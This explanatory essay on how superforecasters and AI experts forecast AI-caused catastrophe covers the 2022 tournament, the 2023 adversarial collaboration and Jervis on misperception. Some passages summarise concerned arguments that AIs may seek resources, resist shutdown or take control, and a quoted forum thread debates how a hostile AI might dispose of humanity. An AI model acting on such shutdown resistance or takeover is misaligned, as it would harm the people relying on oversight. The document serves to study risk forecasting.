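# How Concerned and Skeptical Forecasters Read the Same Evidence About AI Risk

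## Who are the concerned and skeptical forecasters, and how far apart are they?

Some people who study artificial intelligence think there is a serious chance that it will kill most or all of humanity this century. Others, who have heard the arguments, put the chance at a fraction of one percent. To compare these views, researchers ask for a probability forecast, which is a number between 0% and 100% for a precisely worded event by a given date. This precision matters because "AI risk is high" could mean 2% to one speaker and 40% to another, and writers have used "AI risk" for everything from a nuisance to human extinction.

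Much of the evidence comes from a 2022 tournament run by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. In the tournament, an AI *catastrophe* meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of all humans within five years, and AI *extinction* meant AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive.

Researchers judge forecasters by their records over many questions, because no single outcome can show that a forecast of 3% was wrong. Of all the events to which a good forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten should happen. Superforecasters are generalists with unusually good records of this kind. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the Institute, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues identified them in earlier tournaments,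 on questions such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether a certain country would see protests. These records cover short-range questions, and nobody has a track record on forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, cite one large comparison in which the average question stayed open for 214 days, and they note that most evidence on such forecasting covers horizons of zero to two years.

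"Domain expert" is a looser label. Karger's team wrote to people in universities, industry and think tanks who worked on AI, biological risk, nuclear weapons or climate change, and asked them to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history. The resulting group included well-published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists who study existential risk. Karger calls it a convenience sample, which seems right because it consists of experts who were willing to spend months on a forecasting exercise.

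A forecaster's *prior* is the probability they hold before seeing a piece of evidence, and an *update* is the change they make after seeing it. A *crux* is a nearer-term question whose answer the forecaster expects to shift their view of the long-term question. For example, a forecaster might say they would be far more worried about 2100 if, before 2030, an AI system were able to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

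### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June through October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Williams, writing with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, also writing with the Institute, reverses these figures, which must be a mistake because Hadshar's own table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants had to forecast the main risks at several dates up to 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

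Participants first forecast alone. Then they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the last each team read other teams' forecasts and revised again. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage, producing more than five million words of argument. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners got cash prizes.

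For questions that would resolve soon, the Forecasting Research Institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, under a scoring rule that pays best when people report what they really believe. When the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of 172 questions had known answers, all of them short-term. Bonuses don't work for questions about 2100, because a $10 bonus payable in eight decades motivates nobody, and no one could collect a bonus for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary tournaments fit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy is very slow and good early indicators are hard to find.

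The organizers get around this with *reciprocal scoring*. Each forecaster gives a personal forecast, which doesn't affect their pay. They then predict the superforecasters' and the experts' answers without seeing them, and earn more the closer those predictions come. The organizers can work out the payment as soon as the forecasts are in. The idea is that if a group is careful and well informed, the best guess at its answer is also the best guess at the truth. The method depends on the group meeting that condition. Karger gives the example of someone who has to predict a random New Yorker's opinion on a complicated subject, and who would do best to say 50%.

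Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring works on short-run questions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which 1,284 people recruited online completed ten forecasting tasks. One group had no incentive for accuracy, a second was paid for being close to the truth, and a third was paid for being close to a panel of superforecasters. The third group was clearly more accurate than the first and about as accurate as the second, and it spent as much time and looked up as many sources as the second. The review fairly objects that these people were predicting the answers of a separate panel of proven forecasters, which is more a related method than reciprocal scoring itself.

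In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This result favors the skeptics, but it is easy to overinterpret. Among AI experts, the top fifth on reciprocal scoring gave a median of 0.24% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years comparing forecasts, so they may have done better because they already knew one another's views.

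### How far apart they ended up

These are the final medians (the middle answer in each group) for AI, as Hadshar reports them.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

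The AI experts' estimates for 2100 are about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. For 2030, the two groups' extinction estimates differ by a factor of 200, though both are tiny. The AI experts' much-quoted 3% is the median answer of only 29 people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes AI as the topic on which experts and superforecasters were furthest apart. That is true in percentage points but less clear in ratios. Nuclear experts gave about a 0.5% chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 and superforecasters about 0.07%, a sevenfold gap that is nearly as wide as the one on AI. Someone multiplying a probability by the harm a disaster would cause should use the ratio, while someone trying to keep a risk below 5% should use the difference in percentage points.

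Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at roughly 0.004%. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts weren't just gloomier about everything, since the two groups agreed where there was a base rate (a frequency of past events to start from). It's a decent argument, but it can't establish which group is wrong about risks that have no base rate.

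The two groups were fairly close in their forecasts of AI progress. Experts expected an AI system with a long list of advanced abilities by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply substitute for human labor, arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the experts it rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' median. The groups also disagreed about AI's effect on the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

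It is unclear how literally to take a figure like 0.38%. Most research on forecasting accuracy concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%, and a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament gives another reason for doubt. Several hundred people gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100. When the researchers showed the same people a handful of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. The second answer isn't necessarily better, because when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents picked the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only "very unlikely". As of September 2024, nobody had repeated this test with the experts or the superforecasters, who are more used to thinking in probabilities and would probably change their answers less.

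### Four months of argument

The organizers had hoped that the two groups would persuade each other. In the private first round, the AI experts' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the superforecasters had also moved down, away from the experts, and the experts' median was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start.

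Even that much movement may not be due to persuasion. Karger mentions the news during those months as another possible cause. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so part of the change may reflect who stayed. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions too distant for any result to embarrass them. In support of the second explanation, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

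Many participants had a simpler explanation, that the argument had never really taken place. Some who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described written threads among a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback could take more than a week to arrive. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, described the experience in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. McCluskey had met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the debate should have focused on a few central questions instead of being spread over 59. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and McCluskey admits to having been unprepared to explain why it wasn't. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted this at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* and added that many participants, perhaps including some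 of the "AI experts", had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. Alexander thought a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them.

Other readers suspected the opposite fault, that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. There is some evidence for this too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters who took part may also have been more worried than superforecasters in general, since three told Karger that they wouldn't join because they didn't think the risks were real.

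Karger partly agrees with the complaint about engagement, saying that some exchanges were excellent but others read like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. Karger adds that any study is open to this complaint, because participants could always have spent more hours, and that these participants spent more time than those in earlier work on the subject.

### What "skeptical" means

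The labels "concerned" and "skeptical" come from the 2023 follow-up study, which Rosenberg and colleagues designed to address these complaints. They chose eleven people for each camp because their views were far apart. The concerned camp's median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 started at 25% and the skeptics' at 0.1%, a 250-fold gap. The 2022 groups, which were not chosen for their opinions on AI, ended only six to eight times apart in their forecasts for that date. The camps do not exactly match the split between superforecasters and domain experts. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, but the other two were domain experts, and McCluskey is a superforecaster in the concerned camp.

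The label "skeptical" can also wrongly suggest that these forecasters are unconcerned about AI risk. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one member of the skeptical group wrote. Another said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked, in the survey after the tournament, how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

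## What happened when the two sides studied the question together for eight weeks?

An *adversarial collaboration* is a study that opponents run together. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and the two try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one on AI risk from April 1 to May 31, 2023, partly to test the complaints about the 2022 tournament. If the groups had still disagreed in 2022 only because they hadn't really engaged with each other, eight weeks of close work with well-chosen opponents should have brought their views much closer, but it barely did.

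The team released its report in March 2024, with each participant's forecasts and reasons. A peer-reviewed article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Its abstract refers to two studies, presumably the 2022 tournament and the 2023 follow-up.

### Who took part

The eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the tournament. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the research team or their fellow forecasters with good written reasoning and a cooperative manner.

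To recruit the eleven concerned participants, the team first asked for names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers, and for generalist researchers who knew the subject, at organizations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. It wanted people who could explain the concerned view clearly and who would probably put AI existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. Several of these recruits also had strong public records on short-run forecasting questions, so the study did not simply compare skilled forecasters with AI experts.

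The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years beginning before 2100, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (about 1% of its 2022 level) or the population stayed below one million.

The researchers had the skeptics' tournament forecasts, but they had to guess what the concerned recruits would say. They guessed wrong at least once, because the lowest opening forecast in the concerned group was 4%. The highest among the skeptics was 3%, which was possible because the 1% limit had applied only to extinction. The typical members of the two groups were far apart, but their closest members differed by only one percentage point.

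### Eight weeks of reading, writing and calls

Before the discussions began, the team asked the skeptics to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky about how advanced AI could make this century a turning point in history. Open Philanthropy staff recommended further reading on AI risk. The skeptics could also attend three one-hour question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Open Philanthropy, and most did. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no equivalent reading list or sessions for the concerned group.

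Most of the discussion took place in writing, on a forum and forecasting site that the team built for the project. Moderators looked for the main points of disagreement, opened threads on them, and in a few cases stepped in when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour, one-on-one video call with someone from the other camp, so each person talked to about four of the eleven people on the other side. The two summarized each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. The team moderated about 35 of these calls and left a few unmoderated.

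Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the team turned about eleven of the best into forecasting questions, and participants spent around ten minutes on each. Four questions got about an hour each.

One forum thread illustrates the quality of the debate. Blake, a skeptic (all names are aliases), asked why a practically immortal AI that wanted humanity gone would hurry when it could sterilize people slowly. The next day a moderator gave two reasons. The expansion of the universe puts more resources out of reach every year, and humans who had built one powerful AI might build a rival. Blake replied that a being with a superintelligent grasp of the world would hardly roam the universe "like some digital T-Rex obsessed with resource consumption". Within the hour the moderator answered that almost any purpose, including exploring the universe or creating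 beauty, requires energy and materials. Three weeks later Flint, another skeptic, suggested that an AI in a hurry would do best to leave Earth.

Each reply in this thread engages with the one before it, a kind of exchange that many participants in the 2022 tournament did not get. But a member of the research team argued the concerned side, openly speculating to see where the argument would lead. The skeptics sometimes had to test their views against a moderator instead of a committed opponent.

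The skeptics also put in far more time than the concerned participants. The team asked for three to ten hours a week, or 24 to 80 hours in all, and paid by the hour within that range. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most the team would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31. The reading and seminars explain some of this difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and written reasons.

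Because of this imbalance, the study is a better test of whether the concerned case can persuade skeptics than of whether the skeptical case can persuade concerned forecasters. The skeptics had the time, the reading and the access to experts that critics of the tournament had asked for, so they had a fair chance to be persuaded. The concerned participants spent less time and had no comparable course in skeptical thinking. Many of them had probably heard the skeptics' objections for years, but the study didn't check this.

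### How far the forecasts moved

These are the forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at the beginning and end of the project.

| Group | When | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical (11) | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptical (11) | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned (11) | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned (11) | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

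Rosenberg and colleagues call this "mild convergence", which is accurate for the medians. The gap between them shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, and the concerned median went from 250 times the skeptical median to about 170 times. The ratio between the means barely changed, from about 53 to about 52, because the skeptics' mean fell along with the concerned group's.

The median of eleven forecasts is the sixth-highest, so one or two people could shift it from 0.10% to 0.12%. With groups this small, individual changes are more informative. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typo. If the concerned group's arguments had been persuading the skeptics, more skeptics should have raised their forecasts.

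The concerned group moved toward lower forecasts, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with the skeptics. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited this reaction or the regulation they now expected. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes had shifted and leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the risk, which made a slowdown in research seem more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which that person's original model had barely considered.

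The forecasts of the three people who credited policy fell by a combined 38 percentage points. Multiplying the change in the concerned group's mean by its eleven members gives a total fall of about 51 points. Those three people therefore account for roughly three quarters of the group's movement, and a single person accounts for more than half of it.

Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that leaves people alive, and one gave no explanation. The takeover update may have come partly from the skeptics' repeated argument that it is hard to kill everyone, but it changes the kind of disaster expected and doesn't necessarily mean less worry.

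News and argument are also harder to separate than the researchers' tally suggests. Several skeptics argued that the concerned group paid too little attention to how society would respond to dangerous AI. The participant whose estimate fell from 21% to 18% changed their mind on this point and attributed the change to further thought rather than a particular event, though the discussions may have prompted that thought. The study relies on participants' own accounts of what changed their minds, and people are often poor judges of this.

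A control group of skeptical and concerned people who made forecasts at the start and end of the same two months, without debating, would have shown roughly how much the debate changed people's forecasts. Without one, the concerned group's five-point drop is at best an upper limit on how far the skeptics persuaded them, and only if the news wasn't making them more worried. GPT-4 could easily have had that effect, in which case the skeptics' arguments might have lowered the group's forecast by more than five points. But nobody in the concerned group raised their forecast, so there is little sign of this.

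Concerned participants often said they would change their forecasts little if governments adopted particular AI policies. A few of them then changed their forecasts substantially merely because policymakers were paying more attention to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues list this inconsistency among the study's limitations, because much of the project depended on people predicting how they would respond to future events.

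### Did the two sides understand each other?

At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone, "What do you think are the best three arguments put forward by each side?" They grouped the answers and compared how each side described its own best arguments with how the other side described them. The table shows the results for the main arguments.

| Argument | Whose argument | Did the other side list it? |
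|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Skeptical | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Skeptical | Yes |
| The case for risk is theoretical and lacks real-life examples | Skeptical | Yes |
| People can probably keep dangerous AI under control | Skeptical | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AIs will want to harm people | Skeptical | Only in passing |
| 2100 is too soon | Skeptical | Only in passing |
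| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Concerned | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to a new technology | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is progressing very fast | Concerned | Yes |
| AIs with very different goals will tend to seek resources and resist shutdown | Concerned | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend | Concerned | Yes |
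| Competition will make developers careless | Concerned | Yes |

Both sides summarized each other's case well, and some participants even adopted the other side's tone. Blake, a skeptic summarizing the concerned case, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and said they had no convincing answer on why AIs wouldn't seek power. The skeptics also put much more emphasis than the concerned group did on the argument that even an unlikely disaster calls for great caution if it would be bad enough.

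The skeptics' list clearly omitted one item, the claim that humanity survives only if many things go right, which came first in the concerned group's account of its own case. Alex Lawsen, who took part in the study, pointed this out in the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), a summary that Josh Rosenberg, Avital Morris and colleagues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought this described the disagreement better than the researchers' suggestion that the concerned group was more willing to trust long theoretical arguments.

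Lawsen has a point, because someone who misses this argument will think the concerned group is predicting a long chain of disasters, when its members think they are predicting what happens by default. But the omission may not mean much. In the survey results, the researchers quote only one concerned participant, Yael, on this point. Participants could also name only three arguments each, so skeptics could easily have left this one out even if they understood it.

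The test has other weaknesses. The researchers judged the similarity of the lists themselves, and they pooled the answers of eleven people, so a group could do well even if each member understood only part of the opposing case. A stricter test would ask each person to write the other side's case and see whether that side's members could tell it from their own. The researchers also didn't ask participants during the project whether they felt the other group understood them, but they did ask how satisfied participants were with the other group. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other side misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

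People can also state an argument accurately without seeing why anyone would believe it, as students sometimes do with philosophical positions. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. In their summary they call the study "moderate" evidence that misunderstanding and lack of engagement don't explain the gap, but in their conclusion they call it "strong" evidence. "Moderate" seems right, though the study does rule out the crudest version of the complaint, that the skeptics had never encountered the arguments. In the comments on the forum summary, one reader suspected that the skeptics hadn't thought deeply enough. Another, titotal, replied that the skeptics had spent 80 hours on the subject and that the first reader just disagreed with them.

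### What it means that the skeptics didn't budge

Forum commenters disagreed most sharply about whether the skeptics' resistance counts against the case for AI risk. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament but not the follow-up, argued that it does. Mathers reasoned that long, informal arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if a group of careful people study one for many hours and still find it weak, its supporters should trust it less. Mathers did not claim that superforecasters can put accurate probabilities on extinction by 2100. Mathers also argued that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%.

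Lawsen objected that the researchers had picked these superforecasters because they gave low probabilities, so failing to convince them was much weaker evidence than failing to convince a random group of superforecasters would have been. Lawsen also noted that the skeptics had earned their reputations on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several people in the concerned group had records as good or better.

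Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts in the skeptical group, took a middle position. He argued that the way the team chose the skeptics meant they had to start with low forecasts, but they were free to raise them later. If those forecasts had rested on gaps in their knowledge, many hours of research and debate should have exposed the gaps and raised the forecasts by a few points.

Mathers conceded that the sample was selected, but pointed out that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were much less selected, and that four months of discussion hadn't raised their estimates either. Critics had blamed that result on too little time and the wrong experts. The follow-up fixed both problems, at least for the more skeptical superforecasters, and the result was the same.

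Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that most superforecasters would not have accepted the case for AI extinction as people were making it in early 2023. It is less clear whether that should worry people who believe the case, because the same argument applies to the skeptics' case. Eleven people who knew the subject well listened to the skeptics for eight weeks and still ended at a median forecast of 20%. Mathers could reply that the researchers had selected these people for being concerned, but Lawsen raised the same objection.

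The concerned side has a different selection problem. Open Philanthropy funded the study and supplied one of the seminar speakers, and its staff recommended or approved the concerned participants and chose much of the skeptics' reading. This probably didn't tilt the results, since the skeptics weren't converted. But it meant that they mostly heard one community's case for concern. People who worry about AI for other reasons, or who use different arguments, might have been more or less persuasive.

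The even split between the camps also doesn't reflect how common each view is among AI experts or superforecasters, because the researchers set out to find eleven people for each side. Views varied widely within the camps, too. Initial forecasts in the concerned group ranged from 4% to 65%, and its members often disagreed about which future events would be alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that they were probably measuring many different views of AI risk rather than two.

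### Whether the question was the right one

Another criticism was that the study defined existential catastrophe too narrowly. One commenter, about as concerned overall as the concerned group, wrote under the same summary that the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes they expected. They argued that in a typical takeover, the economy would grow enormously under the AIs' control, and the AIs might keep many people alive. Humanity would lose control over the future, but the outcome would meet neither the output test nor the population test.

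Rosenberg replied that the team had first wanted something closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's broader definition, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They couldn't find a workable wording for judging whether this had happened, and their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The team had also asked about a less extreme event, AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 32% among the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics.

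This reply is only partly satisfying. It shows that the disagreement isn't just about whether a few people would survive, although the ratio between the groups fell from 170-fold on the main question to 32-fold. But a peaceful takeover that kills nobody wouldn't count under either definition. Rosenberg agreed that the team needed better questions about AI gaining control of resources and power, and asked for help wording them.

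Many participants also had little confidence in their own forecasts for a date as distant as 2100. Stella, from the concerned group, called their own forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and Gus, a skeptic, thought such long-term forecasts were very unreliable.

One result suggests some of the answers were unstable. The team asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if, by 2030, AIs had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. When participants had ten minutes to answer, the concerned group found this one of the most alarming possibilities. When they had an hour, the median concerned participant gave 17%, lower than the group's opening median of 25%. One person gave 90% and another gave 6%. If 50 more minutes of thought can make the same event seem reassuring instead of alarming, we can't conclude much from a change of a few points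 over two months.

The participants did at least handle the arithmetic of probability well. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 1% chance, a certain event a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if that event happens. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the event alone would make the chance of catastrophe at least 10% × 50% = 5%. The researchers checked 647 sets of forecasts for mistakes like this and asked people to revise the ones that failed. They eventually dropped 13 sets (2%), six because they were still inconsistent and seven because they implied that catastrophe was impossible or certain if the event did not happen. This suggests that participants were paying attention, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

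### Was it a failure?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #55*, listed the study as "A Failed Attempt at Adversarial Collaboration" and added that minds did not change. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, also considers the results small for months of structured work, and proposes a way of mapping the debate for onlookers that doesn't require the two sides to meet. Both are right that the two sides did not converge, but Rosenberg and colleagues had set out to learn why the groups disagreed. The study helped with that by showing that the most popular explanation, lack of contact, accounts for little of the gap.

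The AI study doesn't look unusual compared with other adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, mostly to settle scientific disputes, and asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. (Philip Tetlock also worked on the 2023 study.) About 34% of the answers described some change, 24% described none, and 41% amounted to "it's complicated". Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a better idea of when each side's theory held. In the AI study, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts by some amount, not counting the corrected typo, but few moved far and fewer still credited the other side.

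The comparison is loose, because scientific opponents usually design an experiment together and then have to face its results, while the AI forecasters had no experiment to run. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that one reason views changed so little is that the two groups began with very different priors, and reading each other's comments gave them little new evidence about what AI will do. The biggest news in those two months was the public reaction to GPT-4, which changed the views of only some forecasters.

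## What did Robert Jervis say about how beliefs decide what counts as a signal?

Governments often face the same problem as the forecasters in the 2023 study. In the 1960s, American scholars disagreed about what the same Soviet behavior meant. Some thought Moscow was acting out of fear, so Western threats only made things worse. Others thought it wanted to expand and that only the threat of force held it back. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) argued that the dispute came from different views of what the Soviet Union wanted, and had little to do with values, methods or general theories of how states behave.

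Jervis offered fourteen hypotheses about how people misread other states. The first is that they fit incoming information into the theories they already hold, and that those theories largely determine what they notice. This effect is stronger when the information is ambiguous and when people are confident in the theory. Expectations also seem to matter more than wishes. American officials wanted to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but they read ambiguous evidence as showing the opposite because that was what they expected.

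Some support for this comes from the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who briefly showed people playing cards, a few in the wrong color, such as a red spade. People needed longer to recognize these cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. After correctly identifying one, they recognized others much faster.

Evidence about another state's intentions is rarely as clear as the color of a card, which a person can determine by looking longer. Jervis compares such evidence to what a person sees with one eye closed. A nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can cast the same image on the retina, and without other clues nobody can tell which is there. Similarly, two people can study a foreign government's behavior at length, as objectively as they can, and still disagree about what it intends.

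### How a mistaken belief survives

Several of Jervis's other hypotheses help explain why people keep a mistaken belief after contrary evidence has arrived. One is about timing. An analyst who receives ten contrary reports over ten months can dismiss each as unimportant or add a small exception to the theory, but the conflict is much harder to miss if all ten arrive on the same morning. The evidence is the same in both cases, so a consistent reasoner should end up with the same view. Letting the timing change the conclusion is therefore a plain error, whereas fitting facts to a theory can be sensible.

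Jervis also considers which ideas a person has available. British and French leaders in the 1930s knew from Napoleon's example that a ruler could have unlimited ambitions, but they didn't think Hitler was such a ruler. Jervis expects this kind of mistake to be easier to correct than one made by people who lack the category or think that nothing real belongs in it.

People also misunderstand messages when the sender and the receiver have different worries. On November 27, 1941, Washington warned General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", by which it meant an attack from outside. Short was mainly worried about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that. Washington didn't realize this, and wrongly believed Short had seen the intercepted Japanese messages that made a surprise attack look possible.

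The last hypothesis is probably the most useful for understanding long disagreements. People tend to overlook that evidence consistent with their own theory may fit other theories just as well. Before Germany invaded Norway in 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading that way. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm it. But an invasion fleet would have started out on the same course. Jervis thinks they should have been less confident in their reading, though he doesn't think it was foolish.

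When two explanations of a leader's behavior predict the same actions, observers can't tell which is right until the predictions differ. As long as Hitler demanded only areas where ethnic Germans lived, his actions fitted both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite all Germans. The takeover of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 (the article says 1938, evidently a slip) fitted only the first, and it convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him. Jervis wonders what would have happened if Hitler had made his demands on Poland before taking Czechoslovakia. Both explanations would still have fitted his behavior, and the British might have gone on misreading him.

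### When it is reasonable to resist evidence

Jervis developed these ideas in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, published in 1976 and reissued in 2017 with a long new preface. The book distinguishes rational from irrational consistency among a person's beliefs. Consistency is rational when it comes from well-grounded beliefs about how things in the world fit together. The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes that covers the book, gives the example of expecting two of your friends to like each other. That is a reasonable guess if people tend to choose friends who have things in common.

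Consistency is irrational when it comes from pressures that the person wouldn't accept as legitimate if they were aware of them, such as the discomfort of admitting that an enemy has done something good. Rational and irrational consistency can look the same from outside. The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that Westerners who distrusted anyone the Soviets praised were putting emotional consistency ahead of logic. Jervis replied that someone who believes the Soviets are aggressive has a logical reason to be suspicious of what they praise.

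One warning sign of irrational consistency is a set of beliefs that all support the same policy but have little to do with one another. Americans who favored a ban on nuclear tests tended to think that fallout was very harmful, that more testing would bring only limited technical improvements, and that a ban would make peace more likely. Opponents tended to reject all three claims. This pattern is suspicious because the harm done by fallout has almost no bearing on how much engineers could learn from another test. But it is only a hint of irrationality, because such beliefs can all be correct. Jervis points out that in 1939 the Finns who wanted to give in to Soviet demands believed both that concessions would do little harm and that the Soviets would otherwise fight, and they were probably right about both.

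He also rejects the idea that analysts could avoid the problem by collecting the facts first and interpreting them afterward, because they need a theory to decide which facts to collect. A purchase order or a troop movement becomes evidence only when someone has an idea of what kind of government would produce it.

Scientists have the same difficulty. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn observed that all research produces results that don't fit the accepted theory, and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that explaining them away was an indispensable part of daily research. Many such results come from faulty experiments or minor errors in the theory, and scientists would make no progress if they dropped a well-supported theory whenever one appeared. But they sometimes dismiss results that matter. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that what he took for a star had moved. He knew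 that stars don't move like that, so he crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second, and missed the chance to discover Neptune.

Jervis thinks we shouldn't be too quick to condemn Lalande, but also that scholars and officials more often hold on to a theory too long than give it up too soon. His support for this second claim is weaker. He cites many cases but doesn't count them, and famous blunders by people who ignored warnings are easier to find than cases of people who gave up a correct theory too early.

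Being right about one question, even one as important as Hitler, is weak evidence that a person reasons well. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but according to Jervis they treated evidence in much the same way, each fitting ambiguous news into what he already believed. Opponents of appeasement were more likely than its supporters to have professional experience of foreign affairs, which may have made them quicker to suspect aggression. Before the First World War, the same suspicion had led officials in the British Foreign Office to overestimate how aggressive Germany was.

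### The weapons that Iraq didn't have

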